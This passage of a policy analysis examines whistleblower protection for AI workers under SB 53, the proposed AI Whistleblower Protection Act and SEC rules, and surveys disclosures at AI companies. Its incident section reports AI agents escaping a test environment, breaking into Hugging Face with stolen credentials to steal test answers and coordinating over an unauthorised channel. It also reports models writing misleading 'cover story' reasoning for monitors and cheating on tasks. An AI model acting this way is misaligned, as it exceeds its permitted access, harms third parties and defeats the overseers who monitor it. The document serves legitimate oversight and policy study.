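Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?*, studied milder misconduct. They measured abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that neither its cash flow nor its normal business explains, and found that these fell after the programme began. Large accruals can suggest that managers are stretching the accounting rules, but they can also have innocent causes, so this is a less direct measure of dishonesty.

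Both findings suggest deterrence, but neither proves it. Dodd-Frank changed many other rules at the same time, and companies were recovering from a financial crisis. Comparing groups of companies removes the effect of changes that affected everyone equally, but not of changes that affected one group more, and the companies that state pension funds invest in may well differ from the rest in size and scrutiny.

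Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed American award programmes in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) and found no evidence that the awards had increased the number or quality of disclosures. Later research by Dey and colleagues on the False Claims Act answers part of that objection. Platt argues in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) that the SEC leaves much of the sorting of tips to private lawyers, and that clients of well-connected specialists win a disproportionate share of the awards. If so, a good tip from someone without such a lawyer may get too little attention.

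Supporters can overstate their case too. The deterrence studies examined the introduction of a programme, so they don't show whether an average award of $5 million deters more wrongdoing than one of $1 million. Yet Stephen Kohn, who chairs the advocacy group National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that it was "fully documented" that larger awards deter more wrongdoing.

### Would the design work for a hidden AI model?

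The SEC's programme relies on a defined offence. Securities law sets out in detail what companies must tell investors, so an accountant who sees invented revenue can be fairly sure that it is illegal. Hiding an AI model from an overseer is an offence only if a law requires the developer to declare that model. Even then it isn't securities fraud unless the developer also misled investors about something that mattered to them. If a company was hiding a model but told investors that an independent body reviewed every model it built, an engineer might already have a case to take to the SEC. The engineer would need to know both what the company had built and what it had told investors.

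An award also depends on there being a penalty to share. SB 53 caps its civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not meet the SEC's threshold. Even without the threshold, a 30% award for one violation would be at most $300,000, far short of the $5 million in the earlier example. Higher fines would allow larger awards, but the whistleblower would still be paid only if the overseer won its case and collected the money.

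A government could make awards depend less on penalties. The SEC pays awards from a fund that held about $319 million in September 2025, but it still calculates each award from the money collected in that case. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a programme that pays an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges. For AI, a legislature could set a fixed award for revealing an undeclared model, to be paid once the overseer confirms that the model exists. A fixed award would help when concealment is an offence with a small penalty. Paying for warnings about lawful but dangerous models would be harder, because someone would have to decide how much danger merits an award.

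The third requirement is an agency that can investigate. The SEC can demand documents and testimony, and it employs people who can read accounts, but it has little experience judging what an AI model can do. Outside evaluators have that expertise but usually cannot force a company to show them anything. An engineer's tip about a hidden model might therefore need to reach both the SEC and an outside evaluator, and the engineer would qualify for Dodd-Frank's award and protection from retaliation only if they had told the SEC.

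Speed also matters more in overseeing AI than in policing securities fraud. A fraud investigation can take years and still recover money for investors. But if a hidden model is writing flawed code or helping to train its successor, the overseer needs to confirm the tip within days or weeks, long before any award could be due.

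## What SB 53 and the proposed federal bills protect

SB 53 gives AI workers who report certain things a legal claim against an employer that punishes them for it, and the main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would do the same. Neither would pay the engineer for revealing an undeclared model. SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Labor Code, *California § 1107*, 2025), while the federal proposal is still a bill.

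California protects most employees only when they report a breach of the law, so the engineer's protection depends on whether hiding the model breaches a duty created by SB 53. The federal bill would also protect people who report a failure to deal with a serious danger, even if no law had been broken, and it would cover contractors. But it would not require companies to disclose anything.

### Two levels of protection in California

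California already had a whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who gives information to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of the law.

SB 53 gave employees of AI developers much more to report under this older law, because it placed new legal duties on their employers. LawAI lists several breaches that any employee can now report, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk, failure to report a serious incident and failure to follow the safety framework that a large developer must publish. Before SB 53, an employee who knew their company was ignoring its own safety framework might have had no violation to report.

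A smaller group can also report dangers that break no law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls them covered employees and defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property
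- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a developer's staff, since anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk of stolen weights. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects the definition to cover most people whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to settle the question, and employees have to decide whether to speak without knowing how it would rule.

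Neither level protects contractors. Legislators removed them from SB 53 during drafting, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The omission matters because AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and to red-team them, which means trying to make them misbehave to find their weaknesses. A contractor who has worked full-time for one developer for years could argue in court that they are really an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument.

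SB 53 does not protect outside firms that evaluate models either. There may soon be more of these firms. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

A covered employee who reports a danger rather than a violation must have reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and that it results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes:

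- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

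These conditions exclude some very serious dangers. A covered employee could report that a model might shut down a hospital network on its own initiative and kill 60 patients, but the report would not qualify if the likely toll were 40. A report that the model might contribute to 300 deaths one at a time would not qualify either, because those deaths would not come from a single incident. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large it is.

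Ordinary product-safety concerns are even further from the threshold. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Such concerns can be well founded without involving a risk of 50 casualties in one incident. An employee who raised them would be protected in California only if they could point to a violation of some law.

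SB 53 sets a minimum size for the harm but not a minimum probability. If a covered employee believes that a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, but it is unclear whether a court would consider a 1% chance material. AI risks are new and hard to estimate, and LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they cannot tell whether their concern qualifies.

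SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds, while most of its disclosure duties apply only to frontier models. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A covered employee could therefore report a danger that the company has no duty to disclose because it comes from a smaller model.

Outsiders may not know which companies the law covers. In late January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI. It could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Employees at other companies might know before the public does that their company has crossed the computing threshold.

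### Where a report can go

A covered employee can report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

The list leaves out California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must send that office their incident reports and their summaries of risks from internal models. An employee can still report a violation to the office, because the older law allows reports to any government agency. But a covered employee who reports only a danger to the office would have no clear protection.

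Neither SB 53 nor the older law explicitly protects someone who goes to a journalist, even when harm is imminent. Private evaluators are not on either law's list of recipients. If a developer hires an outside firm to test its models, an engineer who tells that firm about a model it has not seen may have no protection.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for reporting anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

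These requirements address a failure that Soltes documented at ADT, where staff called repeatedly about the same theft before anyone acted. A company would find it harder to ignore a report when someone has to write a monthly update and the board will see the file. But the exclusion for accused executives works only if the employee knows whom to accuse. An engineer who hears about an undeclared model in a meeting may not know which executives approved the concealment, so the quarterly report could go to them.

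SB 53 also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify one, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel. If 20 people can use it and four of them have worked on the hidden model, a detailed report about that model narrows the possible sources to those four.

SB 53 also sets a lower standard for using the channel than for protection afterwards. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to submit an anonymous report, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to sue over retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

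The attorney general may pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports each year. The published information will be the first official evidence of how much the law is used, though it will leave out employees who reported violations under the older law.

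### When a developer retaliates

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a more demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose a covered employee reports a danger on 3 March and the company dismisses them on 24 March for poor performance. The timing would help the employee show that the report played a part in the dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence for its explanation, such as critical reviews written before 3 March. Without this rule, the employee might have to prove what the managers were thinking.

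The employee can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, which could keep them in their job. The judge needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation might frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the developer pay their legal fees.

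The fine for retaliation is much weaker. SB 53 kept California's existing maximum of $10,000 per violation. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. The same company could owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document. Johnson, Schwab and Koval found that laws against retaliatory firing improved workplace safety only where the penalties were strong enough, so this fine alone is unlikely to deter much retaliation. The damages from an employee's lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent.

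SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A developer building a secret model for the military might argue that its contract's secrecy terms override SB 53. SB 53's text does not extend this exception to the general labour law, so the engineer might still be able to rely on that law.

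### What the federal bill would add

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) with four colleagues in May 2025. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The Senate bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer, not just those of frontier developers. Both a nurse who reported a dangerous diagnostic system and an engineer at OpenAI could use it.

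The bill would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an advanced AI system, and of violations of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. Most important for AI safety, it would also protect reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

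This standard has no minimum number of casualties and no list of weapons or crimes. An employee could report a model that might kill five people, or one that criminals might direct to carry out a cyberattack. But the bill defines the wrong as the failure to respond to a danger, rather than the danger. If a developer found a dangerous ability in a model, restricted access and began building safeguards, an employee who reported the model would need reason to believe that those steps were inadequate. That could be hard to judge for someone who sees only part of the company's work.

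The bill would protect employees who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect those who report internally to a manager, or to a colleague who they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. This would avoid the gap in securities law that *Digital Realty* created, where Dodd-Frank does not protect employees who report only to their managers.

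Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under procedures the bill borrows from a law protecting aviation whistleblowers. That law gives people 90 days to complain and divides the burden of proof the same way SB 53 does. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the person could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

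A successful claimant would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay, interest, and compensation, including legal costs. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and won after two years without work would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. That is less than the $2 million in shares at stake in the earlier example. The bill doesn't mention shares, so the engineer would have to persuade the department or the court to include them in the compensation.

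No contract could waive these rights, and employers could not force workers into private arbitration before they sought relief. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, explains that the bill responds to AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which discourages current and former staff from approaching the government.

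S. 1792 would make such agreements unenforceable against protected reports, but it would not forbid companies from writing them or fine companies that did. The SEC, by contrast, can penalise a company for the wording alone. A departing engineer could still receive an agreement that appeared to forbid all contact with regulators, and might obey it without asking a lawyer. Companies could also still enforce a promise not to criticise them in public, because the bill protects only reports to the government and within the company.

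*AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes changes to address some of these weaknesses. Courts could order retaliation to stop once there was reasonable cause to believe it had occurred, as they already can under SB 53. The amendments would also protect people who go public when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

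### The engineer's choices

Keeping a powerful model inside the company does not by itself violate SB 53. The law requires developers to publish a report on a model when they deploy it, and it defines deploying as making the model available to a third party for use. The requirement therefore doesn't apply to a model that only the company's own staff use.

The nearest thing to a declaration is the summary that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. It is a summary of assessments, not a list of models. Whether the engineer has a violation to report therefore depends on what the company did:

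- If it assessed the hidden model and left the assessment out of its summaries, it broke the law.
- If it never assessed the model, it had nothing to summarise. But large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage risks from internal use, and must follow it. A company that had promised to assess every model before using it extensively would have broken that promise and the law.
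- If the framework made no promise that covered the model, and the company said nothing misleading about its risks, the engineer may have no violation to report.

However, if the hidden model had deceived its developers to escape monitoring and materially increased catastrophic risk, the company would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, even if it had never released the model.

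The engineer cannot read the confidential summaries but can read the published framework, so the best evidence of a violation may be a comparison between the framework and what the engineer's own team did. If the framework required a risk assessment before a model could write production code, and the team had been using the model for months without one, the engineer's report would be much stronger than one based on an overheard remark.

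To be protected, the engineer would probably have to report a violation rather than a danger. Someone who maintains training software is not obviously responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a narrow reading of "covered employee" would exclude them. A colleague on the safety team would be protected in reporting either, but might not know that the model existed.

Under S. 1792, the engineer would have to identify a breach of federal law or a neglected danger. The bill does not require companies to declare their models, and breaking a voluntary agreement with a federal agency would not necessarily be illegal. But knowingly giving a federal agency false information can be a crime, and the company might have committed one if it assured the agency that its list of models was complete. If the company made no false statement, the engineer could point to the danger of a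 powerful model writing code and running experiments overnight with little supervision. That argument would be more convincing with evidence of particular flaws in the code or of warnings that managers had ignored.

| Question | California: SB 53 and the general labour law | S. 1792, if Congress passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Is hiding the model a violation? | Only if the company withheld an assessment, broke its own framework, failed to report an incident or made a misleading statement | Only if the company broke another federal law or failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
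| Can the engineer report a danger when no law requires the company to act on it? | Only if the engineer is a covered employee and the danger meets the catastrophic-risk threshold | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Who can receive the report? | For a violation, any government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate; for a danger, a shorter list that includes the attorney general | A regulator, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress, a manager or a colleague with authority to act |
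| Can the engineer tell a journalist or a private evaluator? | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |
| What if the engineer is a contractor? | No protection, unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee | The same protection as an employee |
| What if the engineer is wrong? | Protection continues if the engineer had reasonable cause for the belief | Protection continues if the belief was reasonable |
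| Is there an award? | No | No |

Either law would still protect the engineer after an honest mistake, provided there were good grounds for it. The engineer could have had reasonable cause to think the company hadn't sent the state an assessment of the model, even if it had. A single remark in a meeting might not be enough, though. Asking colleagues whether an assessment exists would strengthen the engineer's grounds but could also reveal who was about to report.

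Contractors have the most to gain from the federal bill, although it might not fully protect those who work through an agency. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. So if a developer told an agency to remove a contractor who had reported a hidden model, the contractor could bring a claim against the agency but might struggle to bring one against the developer.

### The case against these protections

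Employers can reasonably object to the breadth of S. 1792. It would apply to almost any business that uses AI, and the phrase "appropriately respond" gives managers little idea of what they must do to avoid a claim. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could report a supposed danger and then claim the dismissal was retaliation. Unproductive employees did much the same in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment when protection was generous.

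The objection has some merit, but S. 1792 is narrower than the rule in that experiment that protected anyone who made a report. It requires the worker to have a reasonable belief, and an employer with good records of the worker's poor performance could defend itself. Limiting the bill to developers of advanced models would address much of the concern about breadth, but it would leave out workers in places such as hospitals and banks.

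Keeping whistleblower reports confidential matters more for AI than for most industries. A report about a hidden model might describe its design, where its weights are stored or how to get around its safeguards. Rivals, criminals and foreign governments would value that information. California requires officials to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass reports on. S. 1792 would protect someone who sent the same details to any member of Congress, but it has no rules for how the recipient should store them. Lawmakers could add such rules without narrowing who can report.

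Securities law and California's labour code already protect people who report illegal conduct, and some would argue that these protections are enough. That argument is reasonable for fraud but much weaker for AI, where a company may be doing something dangerous that no law forbids.

Winshell's criticism of SB 53 is that if politicians advertise protections that cover few people, a worker who is not a covered employee may report a danger, mistakenly believing that the law protects them. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights every year or display a notice at work, but it does not require them to tell other workers that they are not covered.

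Not all supporters of AI regulation treat whistleblower protections as the priority. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and respect for stronger state laws. It called these the minimum and listed whistleblower protections among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". This order makes sense when a company hides a model, because an engineer who reports the model is in a much stronger position if a binding rule requires the company to declare it. Tips would still be needed, since audits of declared models would not cover the hidden one.

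### New York and the European Union

Workers in New York and the European Union have some protections that Californians lack. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that it applies to significant harm to even one person. A contractor in New York could report a dangerous hidden model without finding a legal violation or predicting 50 casualties. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects family members, which LawAI thinks would matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. The directive protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It covers reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office has a channel for anonymous tips. But the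 engineer would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the Act, and many of the Act's duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the market.

### What Congress has done so far

S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists it as still in committee, although 22 groups have written to the committee's chairman to support the bill.

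Grassley and Coons appear to have tried another route, the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that they submitted amendment 6115 to it on 24 June, one of more than 230 amendments submitted that day. The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which means it was available for a vote but the Senate had not taken it up. The list of amendments gives the sponsors but not the subject, so the only evidence linking this one to S. 1792 is that the same two senators led both.

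A bill from October 2026 covers whistleblowers who go to the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive business practices. The bill could help if a developer had misled its customers about safety. It would be less useful for a model that no customer has heard of, unless the developer had publicly denied having it.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Supporters of S. 1792 would then have to reintroduce it and start over in committee.

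Broader AI bills could affect whistleblowers more than any of these, because several would override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, apparently the proposal known as the Great American AI Act. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws.

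By December the federal proposals had changed direction. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three were still proposals on 4 December, and none would override stronger state laws.

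Congress can override all or part of SB 53. If it overrode only the duties to publish frameworks and send risk summaries, California's general whistleblower law would survive, but the engineer would have no breach of those duties to report. A federal whistleblower law that covered dangers as well as violations would make up for part of that loss. A federal rule requiring developers to declare their internal models would do more, because hiding one would then be a violation. Any employee in California could report it, and contractors could too if Congress passed S. 1792.

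## What has come to light at AI companies, and who revealed it

Since 2024 the public has learned of a few facts that AI companies had not disclosed. Insiders probably revealed about half of them, and a victim, outside investigators and the companies themselves revealed the rest. There is no public example of an insider telling an overseer about a model that a developer was hiding from that overseer.

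Insiders have also issued many warnings, for example that a company is moving too fast. Such judgements may be right, but they seldom help an inspector decide where to look. They are therefore less useful to an overseer than disclosures of facts that someone can check, such as the wording of a contract.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from mentioning that it existed, so the people freest to talk were those who had refused and risked their equity.

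Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, was one of them. He expected his refusal to cost him about $1.7 million in equity, which was most of his family's wealth and close to the $2 million in the earlier example. After the story broke, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

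All this took about a week, partly because the evidence was a set of documents that Vox could read and publish. An engineer who reported a hidden model would have a harder time proving that it existed.

In July 2024, whistleblowers who were not publicly named complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to a whistleblower award and ask the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities, which Rule 21F-17 would forbid. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed the ban on criticizing the company. Of the cases described here, this is the only one in which insiders are publicly known to have taken a hidden fact to a regulator. They could take it to the SEC because it concerned a contract. The SEC has no comparable authority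 over how a company trains its models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident became public because it had a victim. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Decoder reports that they were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity leading to the break-in began in May, and that the attack itself started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

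Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

In that respect the prototype resembles the engineer's model. The prototype gave outsiders no signals until it attacked one of them. An overseer can't rely on such an attack, because a model that only wrote code and ran experiments inside the company would have no outside victim to report it. No public evidence shows that OpenAI was hiding the prototype from an overseer with a right to know about it.

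In October 2026, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman about a weakness that some insiders had noticed before the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Citing the New York Times, they said two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings.

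OpenAI has since said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the events, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. This result supports the employees' view that the monitoring had been inadequate, although an attack is easier to catch in hindsight than as it happens.

If the lawmakers' account is correct, the two employees warned people who had the power to fix the problem, but those people put the schedule first. An outside overseer might have responded differently, but nothing public suggests that the employees contacted one before the attack. A study that recorded only who exposed the incident would list Hugging Face and omit the employees.

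After the attack, OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spend six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety research group, joined them under contract to METR. They found that the agents had used a shared message board, which nobody had authorised, to coordinate the attack. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Platformer points out that OpenAI invited the researchers voluntarily and was not required to publish so much detail.

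METR's 91-page report shows how much evaluators can find out in a few days when a company cooperates. But they were investigating an incident that Hugging Face had already made public, so their success is little evidence that they could have discovered the incident themselves.

### Later incidents

Other break-ins came to light after July. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), a Fortune commentary, lists incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies. Its three writers are advocates who help AI whistleblowers, and they argue that OpenAI can't be trusted to police itself. They say it kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

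The commentary relies on reports by Reuters and the New York Times for these incidents. METR's investigation can't confirm them because it focused mostly on the week of the Hugging Face attack. Altman conceded that the company's disclosures had been slow, saying "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." The delay could have come from a wish to hide the incidents or from the time it took to investigate them.

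News reports are consistent with the commentary's claim that OpenAI spoke up about Hugging Face only after Hugging Face, the victim, had done so. The commentary's broader claim, that under voluntary rules any frontier developer shares what it wants and hides the rest, is harder to support. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has disclosed that its agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. OpenAI staff revealed the activity in May at Black Hat, a security conference. Companies evidently report some embarrassing facts, though these reports don't show what they left out.

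### Who revealed each fact first

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported on a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns the technique had raised. The concerns were about whether people could still monitor the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. The source has not come forward.

The table leaves out the Medicare and US government incidents, because it is unclear who first revealed them.

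| First revealer | What was not public | Route | What followed for the revealer | The company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | OpenAI's exit terms on equity and criticism | Vox | Kokotajlo risked his equity but kept it | OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, and it dropped the terms |
| Insiders | Terms in OpenAI's agreements that discouraged reports to regulators | Complaint to the SEC | They stayed anonymous in public | Its policy protected such reports |
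| Probably an insider | A technique said to make Astra harder to monitor | The Information | Unknown | Its chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor |
| Probably insiders | Staff warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack | The New York Times | Unknown | Its August reply to Casar did not mention them |
| Victim | The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own disclosure | Not applicable | Its agents were responsible, and it invited outside researchers to investigate |
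| Outside investigators | The incident involving a German-language wiki | Reuters | Not applicable | Altman conceded that disclosure had been slow |
| Company | The agents' activity from May | OpenAI staff at a conference | No reprisal reported | OpenAI disclosed it |
| Company | Escapes from Anthropic's test environments | Anthropic's own reports | Not applicable | Anthropic disclosed them |

Insiders account for four of the eight rows, but we can't estimate from this how often they expose secrets at AI companies. Even if the rows were eight independent cases drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for the insiders' share would run from 16% to 84%. The rows are also not independent, since two concern the same set of agreements and three concern the Hugging Face attack. Counting each of those groups as one case would change the shares considerably.

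Seven of the eight rows also concern OpenAI. OpenAI may have had more to hide than its rivals, its staff may talk more, or journalists may pay it more attention. The table doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and it includes only secrets that got out.

These few cases show that insiders at AI companies can get hidden facts to journalists and to a regulator, and at least once the company changed its conduct within days. The OpenAI staff who spoke at the conference were the only insiders in the table to reveal a fact under their own name while still working for the company. Fear of retaliation would explain why no others did, though with so few cases it could be chance.

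The lack of any case involving an undeclared model is hard to interpret. Developers may not be hiding any. Few laws yet require them to declare internal models, so not declaring one would rarely count as concealment. Employees may also know of hidden models but have kept quiet or reported them in confidence.

### Warnings about risk

The best-known statement by AI insiders is "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. They urged AI companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The thirteen signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, as the South China Morning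 Post reports in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

The letter did not describe any particular incident or hidden system, an omission Platformer raised in an article titled *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories might have had nothing specific to reveal, or the agreements they were complaining about might have prevented them from speaking. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited the employees' concerns in a letter to Altman and wrote that OpenAI appeared to put commercial success ahead of transparency and safety.

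Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, reached far more people with his warning. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts about the dangers of AI. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He left two months before his stock options would have vested, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Most employees who resign forfeit unvested options, as Coxon did, whereas OpenAI's agreement threatened equity that Kokotajlo and others had already earned.

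Coxon's willingness to give up the money is a good reason to think him sincere, but it doesn't make his claims easier to check. The Jamaica Observer reports that he said at the New York City Council in October that the leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing objectives their developers never assigned. This claim is about the limits of current science and is hardly secret. In the month Coxon resigned, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

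*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) is an Axios report on staff fears about unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far more powerful than those on sale, and that the companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. One option under discussion was to keep the most advanced models for internal use, which would leave outsiders with even fewer signs of what those models can do.

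OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Axios had two dozen sources, so it was probably not relying on a few unhappy employees. But some of those who described the debates were outside the companies, and Axios could not show how many of the sources' colleagues agreed with them. The report is mostly a warning, but it includes one important claim that an overseer could check by asking for the relevant test results and logs. Sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover story" reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some circumstances, SB 53 would also require the developer to report such behavior.

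### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

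OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The researchers published a letter in reply on 8 October. The next day, OpenAI repeated that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", CBS News reports in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what any of the three had done.

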